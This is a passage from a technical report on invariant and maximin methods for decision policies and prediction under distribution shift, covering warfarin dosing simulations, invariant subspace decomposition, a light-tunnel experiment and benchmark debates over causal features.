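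They then simulated a log for these patients. The logging policy chose randomly among the three dose levels, with higher probability for levels close to the dose predicted from body mass index. They trained each method on three clusters and tested it on the fourth, rotating through all four. The invariant method took the 20 subsets with the largest p-values (those with the least evidence against invariance) and kept the three with the highest cross-validated reward. A second method ignored invariance and kept the three subsets with the highest reward. A third used all the features.

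All three methods performed about equally well on every cluster. Saengkyongam and colleagues conclude that an invariant policy can offer stability without losing predictive power. But they also note that the test clusters may not have differed much from the training clusters, in which case the study couldn't show any benefit from stability. The way they built the clusters may have contributed to the similar results, because race is one of the recorded features and a policy that used it could already account for some of the differences between clusters.

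They also intersected the accepted sets to look for causes of the reward, but the intersection was empty, which can happen when features are strongly correlated. A weaker analysis suggested that at least one of race and the gene VKORC1 influences the reward directly or indirectly.

To create a case where invariance mattered, they removed the two genetic features and added an artificial predictor. This predictor was a weighted sum of the two features, multiplied by a number that varied by cluster. This made the genetic features hidden variables and the new predictor an unstable proxy for them. The logging policy used this proxy along with body mass index.

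Now the invariant method beat the other two in most test clusters. It performed nearly as well as an oracle built without the artificial predictor, except when cluster 3 was the test cluster. In that case it failed to exclude the predictor, possibly because the other three clusters didn't differ enough for the test to detect the instability.

Among subsets with similar training rewards, those with larger p-values tended to do better in the held-out cluster, which is some evidence that the ranking is useful. However, the ranking always produces 20 candidates, even if the test rejects every subset. P-values are also mostly random among truly invariant sets, so the order within that group means little.

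In the second experiment, the method usually found an unstable feature planted in real patient data. In the first, no naturally occurring unstable feature made the other methods fail, so the study does not show how often invariance would help in actual dosing.

### Too many subsets

With d features there are 2^d subsets. Ten features give 1,024, which is manageable, but the 93 features in other versions of the warfarin data would give about 10²⁸. Peters and colleagues suggest capping the size of the subsets, and a cap of three features would leave 134,138 to test. They also suggest starting by discarding features that don't help predict the outcome. If this screening keeps all the true causes with probability at least 1 − α, the overall guarantee weakens only from 1 − α to 1 − 2α.

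Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest a greedy search as an alternative. It starts with the empty set and, at each step, tests every set formed by adding or removing one feature. If any of these sets pass, it moves to the one with the highest expected reward. Otherwise, it moves to the one with the largest p-value. Each step needs only d tests, but the search can miss the best invariant set. Because it also selects passing sets by expected reward, it is just as exposed to false acceptances as the full search.

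### Too little variety, and invariance that breaks later

If the environments are identical, every set passes. The method can also miss causes when the environments differ. In an example from Peters and colleagues, an outcome is the sum of two causes, V and W, plus noise, and W equals −V plus noise of its own. V raises the outcome directly and lowers it through W by the same amount. Besides the original environment, the example has one that fixes V at zero and another that fixes W at zero. If V and the noise in W have the same distribution, the outcome has the same distribution in all three environments. The empty set is therefore invariant, and the method finds no causes.

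Such exact cancellations are rare. Peters and colleagues show that in some linear models, changing a single well-chosen cause is enough to identify all the causes, so what the environments change can matter more than how many environments there are. Merging environments gives each one more data but hides differences between the ones merged. In the warfarin study, clustering 21 research groups into four may have hidden some of the variety the test needed.

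More data from the same environments cannot show whether a feature set will stay invariant in new ones. The method assumes that any set invariant in the observed environments is invariant in all environments, and the worst-case guarantee for invariant policies depends on the same assumption. If every hospital in the log used the same laboratory test and a new hospital uses a different one, a set containing the test result could pass every check on the old data and still not be invariant at the new hospital.

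Holding out one environment, as in the warfarin study, tests whether the invariance extends to an environment the learner didn't use. This is only a partial check, because it reveals little about kinds of change that none of the environments contain. The *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) raises a similar problem for causal discovery in general, where analysts can rarely validate a result with the data at hand and so don't know whether to trust it.

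The search can also miss an invariance that holds for a function of several features but not for any set of the features themselves. For example, the difference between two blood readings might have a stable relationship to the reward even though neither reading does, and a test of whole features would reject both.

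## Splitting a changing linear relationship into a fixed and a varying part

Suppose a clinic takes two readings, X₁ and X₂, from every patient. Each has mean zero and variance 1, and the correlation between them, ρ_t, changes over time. The outcome is

Y_t = (1 + s_t)·X₁ + (1 − s_t)·X₂ + noise

where s_t changes too. The coefficient vector is θ_t = (1 + s_t, 1 − s_t), so neither coefficient is stable. Rearranging the terms gives

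Y_t = (X₁ + X₂) + s_t·(X₁ − X₂) + noise

The coefficient on the sum of the readings is always 1, and only the coefficient on their difference changes. In the notation θ_t = β + δ_t, the invariant component β is (1, 1) and the residual component δ_t is (s_t, −s_t).

Neither reading alone has a stable relationship to Y either. The slope from regressing Y on X₁ alone is 1 + ρ_t + s_t·(1 − ρ_t), which changes with s_t and ρ_t, and the slope on X₂ alone also changes. A policy restricted to invariant subsets would therefore have no features to use and would treat all patients alike. In *Invariant Subspace Decomposition*, Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2025) instead look for stable directions, which are weighted combinations of features. They developed the method for prediction, and the bandit algorithm that Lazzaretto and colleagues published in 2026 builds on the same split. In a bandit problem,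 Y is the reward and X is the feature list x(c_t, a_t).

### Coefficients that never do harm

The method judges a coefficient vector b by its explained variance at time t:

ΔVar_t(b) = Var(Y_t) − Var(Y_t − X_t·b)

The explained variance is the amount by which the variance of the outcome falls when we subtract the predictions. A negative value means the predictions are worse than predicting the same number for everyone. The true θ_t always has the highest explained variance. Lazzaretto and colleagues call a vector "never harmful" if its explained variance is never negative.

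Outdated coefficients can easily be harmful. Let ρ_t = ½, and suppose s_t = 1 throughout the training period. With enough data, least squares gives (2, 0), which uses only X₁. If s_t then falls to −2, the true coefficients become (−1, 3), and the explained variance of (2, 0) drops from 4 to −2. The explained variance of β is 3 in both periods. The maximum for any linear rule is 4 in the first period and 7 in the second.

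Expanding the definition shows what protects β:

ΔVar_t(b) = Var(X_t·b) + 2·Cov(Y_t − X_t·b, X_t·b)

A vector is time-invariant if, at every time, its prediction has zero covariance with the part of the outcome it leaves unexplained. Its explained variance is then the variance of its predictions, which can't be negative and doesn't depend on θ_t. This variance can still change when the distribution of the features changes. For β in the example, it is 2(1 + ρ_t).

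To check the condition for β, note that the unexplained part is s_t·(X₁ − X₂) plus noise. Its covariance with X₁ + X₂ is

s_t·(Var(X₁) − Var(X₂)) = 0

The correlation has dropped out, so ρ_t can change freely, but the equal variances are essential.

The zero vector also satisfies the condition but explains nothing, so the useful target is the time-invariant vector that explains the most. Lazzaretto and colleagues prove that β is that vector if every time-invariant vector lies in the invariant subspace.

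### Why the two parts must stay uncorrelated

Suppose the variance of X₁ rises to 2 while X₂ keeps a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The sum still has a coefficient of 1 in the equation for Y. But if we regress Y on the sum alone, we get a slope of 1 + s_t/3, because the sum is now correlated with the difference and picks up some of its changing effect. An estimate of β from years of such data would depend on the values of s_t in those years.

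The general method therefore divides the p-dimensional space of feature directions into two perpendicular subspaces, the invariant one with p_inv dimensions and the residual one with p_res, and makes two requirements. The part of the features that lies in one subspace must be uncorrelated with the part in the other at all times. And within the invariant subspace, the coefficient vector with the highest explained variance must be the same at all times. The separation theorem states that, under these requirements, θ_t is the sum of two vectors:

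- β, the vector in the invariant subspace with the highest average explained variance over the historical data
- δ_t, the vector in the residual subspace with the highest explained variance at time t

A regression with p unknowns thus becomes two separate regressions, and only the one for δ_t needs recent data.

The theorem applies to future times only if both requirements continue to hold. As with invariant subsets, old data can't confirm that they will. In the example, an instrument upgrade that made one reading noisier than the other would break the first requirement, even if the biology stayed the same.

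Lazzaretto (2026), in *Exploiting invariance to learn under distribution shifts*, describes the fixed β as a stable predictive parameter with no straightforward causal interpretation, so it doesn't show what causes the outcome. But the method also doesn't need a stable causal mechanism.

### From old records to two subspaces

In practice, the learner has to estimate the subspaces from historical data. It first splits the data into time windows, because a single observation per time point isn't enough to estimate how features vary together. Within each window, it estimates the covariance matrix of the features and a full set of regression coefficients. The covariances should be roughly constant within a window, though they can differ a lot between windows.

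The next step, joint block diagonalisation, finds one rotation of the feature axes that sorts the new coordinates into groups (blocks) so that coordinates from different groups are uncorrelated in every window. Coordinates within a group may still be correlated. In the two-reading example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates (X₁ + X₂)/√2 and (X₁ − X₂)/√2. Their variances are 1 + ρ_t and 1 − ρ_t, and their covariance is zero whatever ρ_t is, so each forms its own group.

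With real data, no rotation achieves this exactly because of sampling error. Lazzaretto and colleagues use an existing algorithm to make all the matrices as nearly diagonal as possible, then group coordinates that are still noticeably correlated.

This step uses only the features, not the outcomes, and it works best when the covariances vary, although such variation is a nuisance for most methods. If ρ_t were zero at all times, the coordinates would be uncorrelated along the original axes and after any rotation. A learner that kept the original axes would then find two changing coefficients and no fixed part. The answer is unique if, at some time, the covariance matrix has p different eigenvalues, which are the variances along its principal axes. In the example, ρ_t only has to differ from zero once.

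The learner then sorts the groups into fixed and varying ones:

1. It averages the coefficient estimates from all the windows, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and keeps only the part that lies in the group's directions.
2. In each window, it computes the correlation between the predictions from that part and the errors they leave. This is the time-invariance condition again, with a correlation in place of the covariance so that the scale doesn't matter.
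3. It classes the group as fixed if the average size of these correlations is below a threshold.

Lazzaretto and colleagues set the threshold by cross-validation. They split the historical data into ten blocks and, for each candidate threshold, measure how well the whole procedure predicts in the block left out. They then choose the lowest threshold whose score is within one standard error of the best score, which puts fewer directions in the invariant subspace than the best-scoring threshold would.

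This caution makes sense because the two mistakes have very different consequences. If the learner classifies a fixed direction as varying, it has one more coefficient to estimate from recent data. If it classifies a varying direction as fixed, β contains an outdated effect that recent data cannot correct, because the later update changes coefficients only in the residual subspace.

The learner estimates β by an ordinary least-squares regression of all the historical outcomes on the p_inv fixed coordinates. To estimate δ_t, the learner subtracts the predictions of β from the outcomes in the adaptation data and regresses the remainder on the p_res varying coordinates. This requires δ_t to be roughly constant over the adaptation data, but not over the historical data. In one simulation, Lazzaretto and colleagues redrew the varying coefficients at every time point of the history, and the estimate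 of β still approached the true value as the history grew.

Perpendicular subspaces are convenient but not required. Lazzaretto and colleagues show that allowing slanted axes never shrinks the fixed part and can enlarge it. In one of their examples with three features, every rotation leaves two features in the same group, but slanted axes separate all three. The regressions for β and δ_t keep the same form, although they no longer maximise explained variance separately. The linearity assumption is harder to drop, and Lazzaretto acknowledges in the thesis that either the stable or the changing part of a relationship may be nonlinear in complex real data.

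### When predicting with β alone is the safest choice

The split lets a learner predict with β alone when it has no recent outcomes (the paper's zero-shot task), or with β + δ_t when it has adaptation data. In the example with ρ_t = ½ and s_t = −2, β alone explains a variance of 3, and adding a perfect estimate of δ_t raises this to 7. Ignoring the varying part can therefore leave much of the variance unexplained. This leaves open whether β alone is the best choice when the current δ_t is unknown.

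Take a single varying direction. Let Z be the feature along it, with variance v and true coefficient δ, and suppose we guess the coefficient d. Z contributes δ²·v to the variance of the outcome, and (δ − d)²·v of this is left after we subtract d·Z. The guess therefore explains

δ²·v − (δ − d)²·v = (2dδ − d²)·v

With d = 0, this is always zero. With any other d, it is negative if δ is zero or has the opposite sign to d, and positive only if δ has the same sign as d and is more than half as large. So if δ may be zero or change sign, d = 0 has the best worst case, which means predicting with β alone. If δ can be arbitrarily large in both directions, every other guess has an unlimited worst-case loss. The general theorem covers this case, where δ_t can be any vector in the residual subspace, and shows that no coefficient vector has a higher worst-case explained variance than β.

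A time when δ = 0, and the unstable information is useless, plays the role that the confounding-removing environment did for policies.

The conclusion also depends on measuring success by explained variance, which compares a rule with making no prediction. Suppose δ lies between −1 and 2. The guess with the best worst-case explained variance is 0, but the guess with the smallest worst-case squared error is the midpoint, 0.5. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014) define both criteria in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*. They prefer explained variance because a few unusual coefficient values can drastically change the answer under squared error, but can only leave it unchanged or pull it towards zero under explained variance.

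### What the maximin effect keeps

Now suppose δ always lies between 1 and 2. Because δ changes, its direction belongs to the residual subspace, and β leaves out that direction. But the guess d = 1 explains (2δ − 1)·v, which is at least v, so using β alone loses a guaranteed gain.

The maximin effect of Meinshausen and Bühlmann captures such gains. It is the vector whose lowest explained variance, over all the coefficient vectors that can occur, is as high as possible:

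b_maximin = the b that maximises min over t of ΔVar_t(b)

They prove that if the covariance of the features is constant, the maximin effect is the point closest to zero in the set of all possible coefficient vectors and their weighted averages. Distance here means the variance of the predictions. If the set contains zero, no rule can guarantee anything, and the maximin effect is zero. For δ between 1 and 2, the maximin effect is 1.

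The paper's example has two independent features with variance 1. The first has a constant coefficient of 1, and the second has a coefficient η spread evenly between −4 and 6. Pooled least squares gives (1, 1) because the average of η is 1. The explained variance of this fit is 2η, which averages 2 but falls to −8 in the worst case. The maximin effect is (1, 0), and its explained variance is always 1. It equals β here because η can change sign.

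The maximin effect and β differ when the varying effect never changes sign. In the clinic example, let ρ_t = ½ and let s_t lie between 1 and 2 throughout the historical data. The maximin effect is then (2, 0), and its explained variance is at least 4, compared with 3 for β. But this same vector had an explained variance of −2 when s_t fell to −2. The maximin guarantee covers only the coefficient values that were possible in training, whereas β remains harmless for any δ_t in the residual subspace.

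Lazzaretto and colleagues give a two-feature example where this matters. The coefficient in the varying direction lies between 1 and 3 in the historical data and between −1.5 and 1 afterwards. The best maximin guess based on the historical values is d = 1. Afterwards, the contribution of that guess ranges from a gain of v to a loss of 4v.

So the choice between them depends on whether past variation is a good guide to future variation. Sometimes it is good enough, as when Meinshausen and Bühlmann forecast the euro–dollar exchange rate one minute ahead from the last five minutes of returns on twelve financial futures. Least squares had more than half a million training observations for 60 coefficients, but it did well only in the early part of the training period and much worse on later test data. They then divided the training data, rather arbitrarily, into three consecutive blocks and maximised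 the explained variance in the worst block. The resulting forecasts performed more evenly over time, and about as well on the test data as in training.

The maximin effect is a single vector and doesn't identify which directions vary. This is another disadvantage if recent outcomes are available, because the vector gives no way to limit relearning to a few coefficients.

### How much recent data the split saves

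Suppose there are T0 historical observations and m adaptation observations, all with noise variance σ². Measure the error of an estimate by the expected squared difference between its prediction and the true X·θ_t. Without further assumptions, no method that uses only the adaptation data can guarantee an error below σ²·p/m. Lazzaretto and colleagues prove that the error of the split estimate is at most

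C_inv·σ²·p_inv/T0 + C_res·σ²·p_res/m

The constants C_inv and C_res depend on the covariances of the features, and C_res is close to 1 when m is large. With a long history, the first term is negligible, and the error depends on p_res instead of p. Compared with least squares on the adaptation data alone, the error is lower by at least

σ²·p_inv/m − C_inv·σ²·p_inv/T0

The saving is largest when much of the relationship is fixed and recent data are scarce. The split also works when m is smaller than p but larger than p_res, where ordinary least squares has no unique solution. However, the proof assumes the learner knows the true subspaces, so it leaves out the error from estimating them.

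The paper's simulations include that error. They use p = 10 features, with p_inv = 7 and p_res = 3, and a random rotation so that the fixed directions don't coincide with individual features. The noise variance is 0.64. In the historical data, the fixed and varying parts of the relationship each account for about half the variance in the outcome.

One experiment tested β alone. The three varying coefficients ranged from −0.25 to 1 in the historical data, and Lazzaretto and colleagues set them all to −1 for 250 test observations. On the test data, explained variance was negative for pooled least squares and the maximin effect, and positive for the true β. The estimated β improved steadily as the history grew from 500 to 6,000 observations, and its explained variance was also positive once the history was long enough. They say estimating the subspaces is the method's main limitation, because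 both the rotation and the sorting of the groups are sensitive to noise. Even with their cautious threshold, a short history can let varying directions into the invariant subspace.

Another experiment tested adaptation after 6,000 historical observations. The varying coefficients shifted to −0.5 for 1,000 observations and then to −2 for another 1,000, and the learner re-estimated δ_t from a moving window of the latest m outcomes. The table shows the expected errors in this setting for a learner that knows the subspaces. These errors were calculated for this report using the standard formula for normally distributed features, not measured in the paper.

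| Recent observations (m) | Least squares, all 10 coefficients | Split, 3 coefficients from recent data |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.60 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

With 15 observations, least squares has barely more observations than coefficients, so its error is far above σ²·p/m, which is only 0.43. Lazzaretto and colleagues also measured gains above the theoretical minimum for small m. With estimated subspaces, their method clearly outperformed least squares for small windows, but the two became comparable as the window grew. A version that used the true β had the lower error at every window size. A likely explanation is that errors in the estimated subspaces don't shrink as m grows, while the error of least squares does.

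They also summed the explained variance over 450 test observations, using windows of 30, while the varying coefficients moved from −0.3 to −0.65 and then to −1. Averaged over 20 runs, β + δ_t explained much more variance than least squares on the same windows, and also more than β alone or the maximin effect. Least squares on the historical data could do worse than predicting zero.

The maximin estimates in these comparisons come from the estimator in *Magging* (Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2014). It fits a regression to each subset of the data, then changes the usual averaging step so that the result keeps the effects common to all the subsets.

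### A test with three lamps

The paper's one experiment on real data also uses a light tunnel. A sensor at the far end measures infrared light from three sources. The main lamp shines through two polarising filters, and the angle between them determines how much of its light gets through. Two small LEDs sit beyond the filters, so the angle doesn't affect their light. The task is to predict the sensor reading from the brightness settings of the three sources, without knowing the angle. Physically, the effect of the main lamp should vary and the effects of the LEDs should not, so the experiment checks whether the method can recover a known split. It doesn't show how common such splits are in medicine or elsewhere.

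Lazzaretto and colleagues used the first 7,000 of 8,000 observations as historical data and the last 1,000 as test data. Very little of the main lamp's light got through the filters during the test period. The table gives the fraction of the total variance explained.

| Coefficients learned from the historical data | Historical data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| β alone | 0.019 | 0.062 |
| Maximin effect | 0.477 | −2.194 |
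| Least squares | 0.558 | −10.703 |

Least squares explained more than half of the variance in the historical data, but on the test data the variance of its errors was almost twelve times that of the sensor reading. Only β had a positive score there, explaining 6% of the variance. This is low because the LEDs are weak compared with the main lamp.

The method found only one fixed direction, weighted mostly toward the first LED, though the physics suggests two. In the historical data, the first LED's brightness had a correlation close to zero with the main lamp's, while the second LED's had a correlation of −0.107. Lazzaretto and colleagues suggest that this second correlation is why the method didn't class the whole space of LED directions as fixed. A physically constant effect can end up in the residual subspace because its feature is correlated with one whose effect varies.

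Only one of the three directions was fixed, so there was little to gain from adapting only the other two. With windows of eight observations, β + δ_t explained the most variance over the test period, but only slightly more than least squares on the same eight observations.

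## What a purely invariant policy loses at a particular time

In the light tunnel, β alone explained only 6% of the variance in the test readings. A policy based on β can still choose the best action, because it only has to rank that action first, and it can do so even if every reward it predicts is wrong.

A purely invariant policy ranks actions by β and ignores δ_t. Lazzaretto and colleagues mention only in passing that this can be suboptimal at specific times, but the argument for it is simple and also gives a rough idea of how much reward is at stake.

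### When ignoring δ_t changes the decision

Take one patient and two doses, and let d be the difference between the feature lists of the high and the low dose. The high dose is better for this patient if d·θ_t is positive, and

d·θ_t = d·β + d·δ_t

The invariant policy chooses a dose using only d·β. It picks the wrong dose only if d·δ_t has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude. Suppose β puts the high dose ahead by 3. If δ_t reduces that lead by 1, the high dose is still better and the policy loses nothing. If δ_t reduces it by 5, the low dose is better by 2, and the policy loses 2.

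A large δ_t can therefore be harmless. In the simplest case, the change shifts the rewards of all actions equally, so d·δ_t is zero for every patient. For example, a bad flu season might make everyone do worse by the same amount on every dose, which lowers rewards but doesn't change the ranking of the doses.

In *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023) build a method on this observation. They call a set of features effect-invariant if, among patients with the same feature values, the difference in expected reward between any two actions is the same in every environment. The expected reward is then the sum of a term that depends on the features and the action and a term that depends on the features and the environment but not the action.

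In their example, treatment adds 1 + X to the outcome in both environments, so the best rule is to treat when X is above −1. But one environment raises everyone's outcome by 2 and the other lowers it by 2, and the relationship between X and a hidden variable also reverses between them. On a sample from this model, a test of ordinary invariance rejected X with a p-value of 0.01, while their test of effect-invariance did not reject it, with a p-value of 0.64. A learner that required ordinary invariance would be left with no features, even though X is enough to choose the best treatment.

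The treatment effect can even change, as long as the best action stays the same. A drug whose advantage falls from 3 to 1 is still the right choice. Saengkyongam and colleagues mention this weaker condition in a footnote, but it isn't enough for their worst-case guarantee.

### A formula for the loss per round

How much does a policy lose when δ_t does reverse some rankings? Assume two actions, and let the entries of d be independent and standard normal, so that the feature difference is equally likely to point in any direction. Let the policy rank the actions by some vector w. The expected loss per round, compared with the best action, is then

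|θ_t|·(1 − cos ω) / √(2π)

where |θ_t| is the length of θ_t and ω is the angle between w and θ_t. This formula and the figures that follow from it are original calculations, not published results.

The derivation compares both policies with a coin toss. The best policy chooses by the sign of d·θ_t, so its average gain over a coin toss is half the mean of |d·θ_t|, which is |θ_t|/√(2π). A policy that chooses by the sign of d·w benefits only from the part of θ_t that lies along w, so its average gain is |θ_t|·cos ω/√(2π). The loss is the difference between these gains. The length of w doesn't matter, because doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

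For the invariant policy, w is β. Since δ_t is perpendicular to β, the part of θ_t that lies along β is β itself, and the loss becomes

(√(|β|² + |δ_t|²) − |β|) / √(2π)

The table shows what this means when β has length 1.

| Length of δ_t | Rounds with the wrong action | Average loss in those rounds | Loss per round | Share of the best policy's gain over a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.8% | 0.32 | 0.047 | 11% |
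| 1 | 25.0% | 0.66 | 0.165 | 29% |
| 2 | 35.2% | 1.40 | 0.493 | 55% |

Doubling δ_t from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the loss by 3.5. For small δ_t the loss is close to 0.2·|δ_t|², so doubling δ_t roughly quadruples it. A small δ_t reverses the ranking only when the two actions score almost equally under β, so picking the wrong one loses little. The number of mistakes and the loss from each both grow in proportion to |δ_t|, so the total loss grows with its square. A δ_t of length 0.1 loses only 0.002 per round, which is probably too little to justify estimating it.

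For large δ_t the loss grows roughly in proportion to δ_t, because the policy can't be wrong in more than half the rounds. The invariant policy's gain over a coin toss is |β|/√(2π), or 0.399 here, for every value of δ_t, so the regret rises only because the best policy does better.

These numbers depend on the assumption about d. The loss is larger if patients differ mostly along the directions whose effects change. If β always separates the two actions by a clear margin, a small enough δ_t causes no loss.

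The same formula applies to a frozen policy, which learned δ = +1 along some direction and never updated. If δ is still +1, the frozen policy loses nothing. If δ has become −1, then w and θ_t are at right angles, and the policy loses 0.564 per round, no better than a coin toss. The invariant policy loses 0.165 in both cases, and it loses less than the frozen policy whenever the current δ is below about 0.41.

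As in the earlier example with c, the total depends on how often the relationship reverses. If δ is only ever +1 or −1, the frozen policy has the higher total unless δ is −1 more than 29% of the time. A similar result holds for prediction. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proves that predicting from an invariant subset of predictors is optimal against an adversary who picks the new task. It also gives examples where the tasks are so diverse that this method beats pooling all the data even on average.

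### Why the loss keeps accumulating

If the length of δ_t stays constant, the invariant policy loses the same amount in every round. With |β| = |δ_t| = 1, its dynamic regret is about 165 after 1,000 rounds and 1,650 after 10,000. More historical data wouldn't reduce this regret, since these figures already assume that β is known exactly.

A learner that updates its estimates does worse than the invariant policy at first, because it has to explore. But while θ_t stays constant, the learner's regret grows at most about as fast as √T, so the learner will overtake the invariant policy if θ_t doesn't change for long enough.

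The invariant policy's regret depends on how large δ_t is, not on how quickly it changes. If δ_t jumps to +1 and stays there for 10,000 rounds, the policy loses 1,650 in reward, most of which a learner could have avoided. If δ_t is instead +1 or −1 at random in each round, the policy still loses 1,650, even though δ_t averages zero, because it loses reward whether δ_t is positive or negative. In this second case, a learner could not have reduced the loss by studying past rounds, because they don't help predict the next one.

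### Where the loss comes from

The most obvious loss comes from discarding information that is useful now. If δ_t will be +1 for the next year and the learner has enough recent outcomes to learn this, it can avoid losing 0.165 per round. If it has no recent outcomes and δ_t is equally likely to be −1, it can't avoid that loss because it doesn't know which sign to act on. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues use the invariant subset when they have no examples from the new task, and all the features when they do.

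A policy can also lose reward by protecting against environments that never occur, as the invariant policy did when c stayed between ½ and 2. In an example from Saengkyongam and colleagues, two features are proxies for a hidden variable that changes the effect of the treatment. The strength of each feature's relationship to the hidden variable varies between environments, but only from 0.9 to 1. The features are not effect-invariant, so an invariant policy does not use them, even though they are informative in every environment.

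If δ always lies in the same range, between 0.9 and 1, along one direction, the formula gives a loss of 0.138 to 0.165 per round for the invariant policy. A policy that fixes δ at 0.95 and never updates loses about 0.0002 per round. This second policy needs no recent data, only a reason to believe that the range will hold.

Finally, the learner may label a stable direction as unstable. This is a minor mistake for an algorithm that relearns the direction from recent data, but it is permanent for a purely invariant policy, which never relearns anything. If |β| = 1 and the learner drops one of β's seven equally important stable directions, the policy loses 0.030 per round even when δ_t is zero. If the dropped directions account for half of β's squared length, it loses 0.117 per round.

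This can easily happen. In the light tunnel, the method found one fixed direction where we would expect two from the physics. A short history can be the cause, but so can the choice of test. In the example where treatment adds 1 + X, a test of ordinary invariance would reject X even with unlimited data, because it requires more stability than the decision does.

A more lenient test will sometimes label a changing direction as stable. Lazzaretto and colleagues note that the extra loss then grows with the distance between the current coefficients and their historical average. Along that direction, the supposedly invariant policy behaves like the frozen policy, which could lose all of its advantage over a coin toss. A cautious threshold makes sense if the learner can relearn what it left out. Otherwise the choice is less clear, because the caution makes the policy perform worse in every round.

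### What restricting the features costs in prediction

We can seldom tell from logs of real decisions what the best action would have been, so the loss from leaving out features is easier to measure in prediction tasks. Nastl and Hardt (2024) measured it in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* for 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset contains several domains, which this report calls environments. They trained models in some domains and tested them in others.

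For each task they compared three sets of features. The causal set contains features that almost certainly influence the outcome and that the outcome is unlikely to influence. The arguably causal set adds features that plausibly influence the outcome, even if the outcome may also influence them, and the full set contains every feature. To predict diabetes, for instance, they had 25 features. Four were causal (education, former smoking, sex and marital status), and 17 were at least arguably causal, including obesity and diet. The full set also includes conditions that diabetes makes more likely, such as high blood pressure.

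Among the best of about 42,000 trained models, those with all features had the highest accuracy in both old and new domains on all 16 tasks, up to error bars. The models with only causal features did badly, and on 7 tasks they more or less predicted the most common answer for everyone.

Causal features gave lower accuracy to begin with, and they didn't hold up better when the domain changed. On seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less with all features than with causal ones. The causal set had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the model was again predicting the most common answer and so had little accuracy to lose. In the five tasks with features that the outcome clearly influences, adding those features to the causal set always improved accuracy in new domains.

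The arguably causal sets came much closer to the full set. On 15 tasks, their drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the full set. So a good part of the lost accuracy seems to come from how strictly Nastl and Hardt chose the causal features. For predicting how long patients stay in intensive care, the causal set had 5 features out of 7,491, and the arguably causal set had 1,445.

### Were the causal features invariant?

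In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) base their reply to Nastl and Hardt on the point that causal features aren't necessarily invariant. They re-examined Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relationship to the outcome changes between domains, for three datasets where the causal features had done worst. The relationships changed most for many of the supposedly causal features, including place of birth and race in the income data, and barely changed for many of the non-causal ones. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the features were mislabelled or hidden variables confounded the relationships, and that a model with all the features did well because it could use stable non-causal ones.

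They add a small simulation in which the outcome depends on one causal feature and several non-causal ones. The strength of the non-causal relationships is a number s, which is 1 in training. The model with all features predicts better when s stays at 1, and the model with only the causal feature predicts better when s becomes −1. They report only these two values, but we can work out where the ranking changes if the causal and non-causal features are uncorrelated. The errors of the full model then grow with (1 − s)² and those of the causal model with s², so the full model is better until the non-causal relationships have lost half their strength.

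The reply convincingly argues that the experiment tested expert judgement about causes, not measured stability. It is less convincing as a defence of invariance in practice, because Nastl and Hardt also tried methods that search the data for invariance. On the eight tasks with enough training domains for these methods, none improved on standard models using the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction selected any features at all on only one of the six tasks for which they report its results.

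In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue that when the distribution of a hidden variable changes between domains, a non-causal feature can improve predictions because it is a proxy for that variable, as X₃ was in the dosing example. They compared the same three kinds of feature set as Nastl and Hardt on datasets from TableShift, the benchmark that also supplied most of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. The table shows the average accuracy in new domains, in percent.

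| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO (minimises the error in the worst group) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM (seeks features with the same best classifier in every domain) | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx (penalises differences in error between domains) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

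The strictly causal features did worst with every method, 2.7 to 7.1 points worse than the full set. But the arguably causal set beat the full set with three of the five methods, so these results don't show that more features are always better. The figures are averages over five random hyperparameter settings rather than results from carefully tuned models, which may explain some of the smaller differences.

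The evidence for the hidden-variable explanation is weaker than the accuracy figures. To show that the relationship between features and outcome changes across domains, Reddy and colleagues estimate how much information the domain adds about the outcome once the features are known. For diabetes they report 2.13, but a yes-or-no outcome contains at most 1 bit of information, so this can't be the true amount. One of their theorems implies that models should learn relationships specific to each environment, but its proof relies on inequalities that don't hold in general. One inequality requires the features to reveal at least as much about the environment when the outcome is known as when it isn't. This can fail when the outcome is almost a copy of the features, because the features then add hardly any information once the outcome is known.

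The proxy argument doesn't depend on either of these. The slides for *When Shifts Happen*, the 2026 conference version by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, repeat the accuracy figures and state that non-causal features help to approximate invariance. On this view, the full set may do well partly because it is closer to invariant than the causal set. The experiments would then measure what a model loses by leaving out good proxies, and would provide little evidence about what a policy loses when it is restricted to features that really are invariant.

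### What such tests can show about worst cases

Nastl and Hardt are right that their findings don't contradict the theory. The theorems are about the worst environment that might occur, but a benchmark contains only recorded environments. The full set of features could do better than the causal set in all of those and still do worse in the next one.

Sixteen tasks is also a small sample. If they were drawn at random from all the tasks people care about, finding no clear win for causal features on any of them would still be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with causal features winning on up to 17% of tasks. But the tasks aren't independent draws, since four use the same American census survey and two use the same intensive-care database.

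The results are much better evidence about typical cases. They make it hard to believe that restricting a model to known causes usually improves accuracy in a new state or a new group of patients. Nastl and Hardt think it is now up to proponents of causal methods to find real benchmarks where these methods succeed. That seems fair if the goal is good total performance over time and the future will look roughly like the past. Someone who can't risk doing very badly in even one environment has less reason to be reassured by these results.

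It is also unclear how much a few points of accuracy matter for decisions. A change that affects every action equally can make a prediction very inaccurate without making a policy worse, but a small error in the predicted difference between two actions can do a policy serious harm. Neither experiment measures how often the ranking of actions would have changed.

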